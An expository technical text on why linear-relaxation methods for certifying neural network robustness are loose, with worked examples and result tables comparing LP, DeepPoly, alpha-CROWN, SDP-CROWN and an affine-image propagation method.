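An error in one layer's intervals widens the intervals in the next. Suppose the interval of an unstable neuron is too wide by a small amount δ at each end. Its triangle has height u|l|/(u + |l|) at z = 0, and the error raises this height by about

```
δ · (u² + l²) / (u + |l|)²
```

which lies between δ/2 and δ. The next layer multiplies the excess by its weights and adds it up over the neurons. If a neuron receives 100 such outputs through weights of 0.1, its own upper bound can be off by 5δ to 10δ. Wider intervals can also turn stable neurons into unstable ones.

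The full LP has the same problem, even though it solves every program exactly. Take x between −1 and 1, set t₁ = x, and let each layer subtract two copies of the same ReLU:

```
tᵢ₊₁ = 4·max(0, tᵢ) − 4·max(0, tᵢ)
```

The true value of every t after the first is 0. But the LP allows one copy to lie on the top edge of its triangle and the other on the bottom, so its interval for t₂ is [−2, 2]. The next triangles are built from that interval and give [−4, 4] for t₃, and the width doubles with every further layer. If the weights were 1 instead of 4, the width would halve with each layer. Supplying the exact interval [0, 0] for t₂ would remove the error from all later layers.

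Salman and colleagues name this recursion as one source of looseness and expect it to be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks. They also point out that the method relaxes each layer over a box of pre-activations, which ignores how the neurons in that layer depend on each other.

### How the shortfall depends on ε

For a fixed network and centre x₀, the shortfall provably shrinks at least in proportion to ε. Let Nⱼ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of Wⱼ, and suppose l and u come from interval arithmetic or a tighter method. Then each neuron in layer i has l and u within εN₁⋯Nᵢ of its value at x₀.

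If no hidden pre-activation is exactly 0 at x₀, every neuron becomes stable once ε is small enough. The network is then linear on the whole box, and the bound is exact.

If some pre-activations are 0 at x₀, the shortfall may stay positive for every ε > 0, but it still shrinks to 0 as ε does. On [l, u], the lines for an unstable neuron in layer i stay within 2εN₁⋯Nᵢ of the ReLU. By the identity that divides a bound's looseness among the neurons, the shortfall is at most the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient. The coefficients are bounded independently of ε, so the shortfall is at most a constant times ε. No faster rate holds in general, since for max(0, x) − max(0, x) with x between −ε and ε, the triangle LP has a minimum of −ε/2 and the true minimum is 0.

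The constant contains a product over the layers, so for a deep network the guarantee may be useful only at a tiny ε. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) analyses the gap in terms of the weights, width, depth and choice of lines, and finds that it can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

### The measurements of 2019

Salman and colleagues ran the three algorithms needed for the split. LP-GREEDY (Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1) gives J, LP-LAST gives F, and LP-ALL, the full LP, gives P. They ran about 100 million jobs, which took 22 CPU-years.

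The networks were trained in three ways. "Normal" training uses ordinary cross-entropy. PGD training uses inputs found by projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves an input to make the network err and returns it to the allowed set after each step. The third method trains against Wong and Kolter's dual bound.

The first experiment measured robust error on the MNIST test set. Robust error is the share of images for which the network misclassifies some allowed input. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gave both bounds.

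| Hidden layers | Training | ε | PGD attack | Mixed-integer solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 2 of 100 | PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| 1 of 500 | PGD | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| 2 of 100 | dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| 2 of 100 | dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

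On the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers, solving every LP exactly lowers the certified error by about 10 percentage points. At least 27 points of the remaining certified error come from the triangle relaxation, because the mixed-integer solver proved that the true error is at most 34.37%.

The network with one hidden layer separates the sources of loss most cleanly, because its first-layer intervals are exact and add no loss. The 7.4 points between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL therefore come from the parallel slope alone, and the triangles account for at least another 29 points.

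Training against the dual bound changes both the size of the gap and the share of it that comes from triangle loss. At ε = 0.1, the LP-GREEDY bound is less than 4 points above the true error, and most of that gap is triangle loss. At ε = 0.3, the bound is 7 points above, and solving the full LP removes all but 0.3 points of the gap. However, the ε = 0.3 network has little practical use because it misclassifies 39% of the unperturbed images.

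The second experiment used binary search to find the largest ε that each algorithm could certify, and compared it with the smallest ε at which PGD changed the network's prediction. It covered fully connected and convolutional networks of various widths and depths, but only ten images per dataset. The table gives averages of both values, in thousandths, for some of the MNIST networks.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
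|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 | normal | 14.19 | 15.11 | 15.83 | 28.14 |
| 9 layers of 100 | normal | 11.35 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 31.37 |
| 9 layers of 500 | normal | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 |
| 9 layers of 500 | PGD | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |
| small convolutional | normal | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 |
| small convolutional | PGD | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 |
| small convolutional | dual bound | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 |

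On these networks, LP-ALL covers 7% to 15% of the distance from LP-GREEDY to the attack. The rest is triangle loss plus whatever the attack missed. Better intervals help more on the deeper networks. With normal training, moving from LP-LAST to LP-ALL raises the certified ε by 5% on the two-layer network, and by 19% and 27% on the nine-layer networks.

The slope loss is harder to read from this table because the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a resolution of 5% of the LP-GREEDY value. In about a dozen of the 27 MNIST rows, LP-LAST is exactly 5% above LP-GREEDY, which probably reflects one step of the search rather than a measured gain. On one untrained CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST has a lower average than LP-GREEDY, which would be impossible with exact optimisation.

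Salman and colleagues summarise the gap between the certified bounds and the attack as a factor of 1.5 to 5 on MNIST, for normal and PGD training, and 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST range fits LP-ALL, but the median gap for LP-GREEDY reaches a factor of about 6.5 on two networks. Dual-bound training keeps the factor for LP-ALL below 1.5 on MNIST but did not help in the same way on CIFAR-10. On the small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, LP-ALL's median was 44% below the attack after normal training, 25% after PGD training and 43% after dual-bound training.

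"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" concludes that there is an "inherent barrier" for methods that relax each activation separately. The mixed-integer results support this for the small MNIST networks, because they show that a weak attack does not explain the gap there.

### The adaptive slope's own gap

LP-GREEDY uses the parallel slope, and LP-LAST takes its intervals from LP-GREEDY. The study therefore does not measure how far CROWN or DeepPoly falls short with the adaptive slope. It does put an upper limit on their tightness, since neither can be tighter than LP-ALL.

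*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) compares DeepPoly with the full LP on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. Its version of DeepPoly also keeps the interval-arithmetic bound wherever that is tighter. The last column counts the images on which a gradient attack failed, so no sound verifier can certify more than that number.

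| Network | DeepPoly | Full LP | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (50.5 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 (0.9 s) | 242 (23 s) | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 652 (7.4 s) | 743 (25 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 373 (38 s) | 482 |

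The results are similar to those for the parallel slope. On the 9×200 network, the LP took about 500 times as long per image as DeepPoly and certified 48 more images, while 604 others remained undecided. The exception is again the network trained for provable robustness, where the LP certifies about half of the images that DeepPoly misses.

The slope loss also takes the least computation of the three to remove. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that existing dual solvers come very close to the optimum of the triangle LP in a fraction of the time a standard LP solver needs.

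Interval loss is harder to remove, because every hidden neuron needs its own optimisation. Marzari and colleagues avoid that work by estimating l and u from sampled inputs. The estimated intervals are narrower and give smaller triangles, but they may exclude values the neurons can take, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. With a chosen confidence, the bound holds on at least a chosen share of the input set.

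### A tighter relaxation of a single neuron

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the pairs (z, a), so a tighter relaxation has to include more than z. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues keep the separate inputs of the neuron. In the small network, r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the top edge of its triangle gives

```
r₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/4
```

This inequality is the average of two stronger ones, r₁ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and r₁ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2, which both hold throughout the input box. The same reasoning gives r₂ ≤ (1 − x₂)/2 for the second neuron. Adding the two bounds that contain x₂ gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum, while the triangle LP gave 1.5. Each of these two inequalities covers only one neuron, but both contain x₂, whereas the triangles' top edges depend on the inputs only through the sums z₁ and z₂.

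In general, let a neuron have positive weights w and bias b, and let each input xᵢ lie in [Lᵢ, Uᵢ]. For a negative weight, the two limits trade places. Choose a set I of inputs, and let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all the others at their upper limits. If ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when one more input j joins the set, then

```
a  ≤  Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ)  +  ℓ(I)·(xⱼ − Lⱼ)/(Uⱼ − Lⱼ)
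     (i in I)
```

Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the input ranges, these inequalities exactly describe the convex hull of the neuron over its input box. For one neuron, the improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a = max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ), with every input between −1 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the true output is 0. The hull allows only that value, while the triangle allows values up to n/2.

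The number of inequalities can be exponential in n, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes only linear time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this fact. FastC2V runs a DeepPoly backward pass, then a forward pass that constructs the point where the bound is attained. At each neuron where this point violates one of the new inequalities, FastC2V replaces the upper line with the most violated one. It then runs a second backward pass with the new lines and keeps the better of the two bounds. OptC2V instead adds violated inequalities to the full LP and solves it again, up to three times for each bound.

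FastC2V certified more images than the full LP on six of the seven networks. On the 6×100 network, it certified 279 to the LP's 201 and took 8.7 seconds per image instead of 50.5. On the large convolutional network, it certified fewer, 691 to 743. A fast propagation method can exceed the limit that Salman and colleagues described because that limit applies to relaxations in z alone. OptC2V certified 429 images on the 6×100 network, roughly as many as a method that relaxes several neurons jointly, but only about half of the 842 that survived the attack.

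No relaxation that treats one neuron at a time can fully close that remaining gap. In max(0, x) − max(0, x), for example, each neuron has a single input, so the new inequalities reduce to the triangle's top edge.

De Palma and colleagues (2021) developed two dual solvers for graphics processors that make the tighter relaxation faster to use. The solvers obtain better bounds than a commercial LP solver in about a tenth of the time or less. De Palma and colleagues also warn against dropping the pre-activation bounds l and u once the new inequalities are in place. Because those inequalities use only the ranges of the neuron's inputs, the resulting bound can be looser than the triangle LP's without l and u.

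### Euclidean balls and the box around them

When the input set is a Euclidean ball, CROWN's last step still minimises its linear function over the ball exactly. The bound becomes loose earlier, at the ReLUs, because their bounding lines must be valid for every combination of pre-activations in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

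Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate this with the function −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the unit disc. Since max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the function equals

```
−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2
```

CROWN's upper lines allow for |x₁| + |x₂| = 2, which happens only at the corners of the square around the disc. The constant is therefore −1, and the lower bound over the disc is −1.71. On the disc, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2. Using that limit changes the constant to −0.71 and the bound to −1.41, which is exact. With n neurons, the constant improves by a factor of √n.

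The same idea works for any coefficients. Suppose the backward pass reaches a layer with coefficients h on the outputs and sends down coefficients g, while z ranges over a ball of radius ρ around 0. A neuron with positive z contributes (h − g)z to the difference h·max(0, z) − g·z, and one with negative z contributes g|z|. The worst case over the whole ball is

```
−ρ · ‖min(h − g, g, 0)‖₂
```

which is the best possible constant for that g. With CROWN's slopes, the box gives the same expression with the sum of the absolute values in place of the Euclidean norm.

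For balls with other centres, Chiu and colleagues derive a formula from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices that can represent dependence between neurons. The formula adds one parameter per layer, and any non-negative values of these parameters give a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune them along with the slopes.

Their experiments also compare alpha-CROWN, which optimises the slopes, with the full LP. The table shows the share of 200 images that each method certified and its average time per image. All the networks were trained to have low sensitivity to the input.

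| Network and radius | alpha-CROWN | Full LP | SDP-CROWN | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 9% (75 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 0% (17 s) | 10% (0.6 h) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, alpha-CROWN certified the same share of images as the full LP in a small fraction of the time. On the MNIST networks, the LP certified 7.5 and 10 percentage points more than alpha-CROWN, but still failed to certify most of the images that survived the attack. Triangle loss is again by far the largest part of the gap. A full semidefinite solver certified 53% of images on the first network, almost all of those that survived the attack, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

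On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, alpha-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images. A bound obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes about a second to compute, certified 47.5%, and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%.

Despite these results, Chiu and colleagues note that many highly ranked entrants in VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, rely on bound propagation. The competition results come largely from box-shaped input sets, and a search over split neurons can make up for a loose first bound. On the fully connected MNIST network, adding such a search raised alpha-CROWN's result from 1.5% to 36%, at about 300 seconds per image.

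### Keeping the shape of the pre-activation set

SDP-CROWN works less well on networks without that special training. To pass from one layer to the next, it encloses the possible pre-activations in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. Multiplying by a weight matrix generally tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the tilted one can be much too wide in the directions where the tilted one is narrow.

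Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, divide the looseness of such methods into two kinds. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of possible pre-activations with a larger, simpler one. Functional loss comes from using linear bounds that are not the best available on that simpler set. They argue that alpha-CROWN has no functional loss over a box of pre-activations, so that all its looseness comes from using the box. The formal claim is that, for any coefficients h,

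```
max over α of [ min over the box of (g·z + d) ]  =  min over the box of h·max(0, z)
```

where g·z + d is the linear bound that the slopes α produce. The equation is correct, but it is a weak test, because α = 0 always satisfies it. A neuron with positive h then contributes 0 to both sides, and one with negative h contributes hu. Interval arithmetic passes the same test. In a whole network, z cannot range freely over the box, so the equation does not show that alpha-CROWN finds the best slopes for the final objective.

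The triangles of one layer together form the convex hull of its input–output pairs over the box, so no convex relaxation of that layer using only the box bounds on z can be tighter. This strengthens the case for the paper's diagnosis. Geometric loss therefore covers both the interval loss and the triangle loss. Narrower intervals shrink the box, but even the smallest box does not capture the dependence between neurons.

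The new method keeps that dependence. Besides using the box and the upright ellipsoid, it describes the pre-activations as Wx + b, with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This description is exact in the first layer, and in later layers its only error comes from the ellipsoid for x. Semidefinite programming gives a bound over such a set with very little loss, but it requires that no eigenvalue of a large matrix exceed a given number, which is slow to enforce. The method replaces this condition with a sufficient test on weighted row sums, which a graphics processor can evaluate quickly. It also optimises g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes g from alpha-CROWN's family of slopes.

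The next table gives the share of images certified for Euclidean balls on five convolutional networks from Salman and colleagues and a later study. None of these networks received the special training.

| Network and radius | alpha-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | The same with search | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
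| MNIST, PGD training, 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

The new method beats the best earlier method on each network, including methods that search, by 17 to 57.5 points without search and by 27 to 63.5 points with it. Without search, it took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with about 2.5 seconds for alpha-CROWN.

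In these runs, the program used the Wx + b description only for the first hidden layer. Much of the improvement therefore comes from representing a single layer's pre-activations more accurately. In tests of reduced versions, optimising g alone tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, and adding the first-layer description tightened them further. The advantage over the older methods grew with the radius of the ball.
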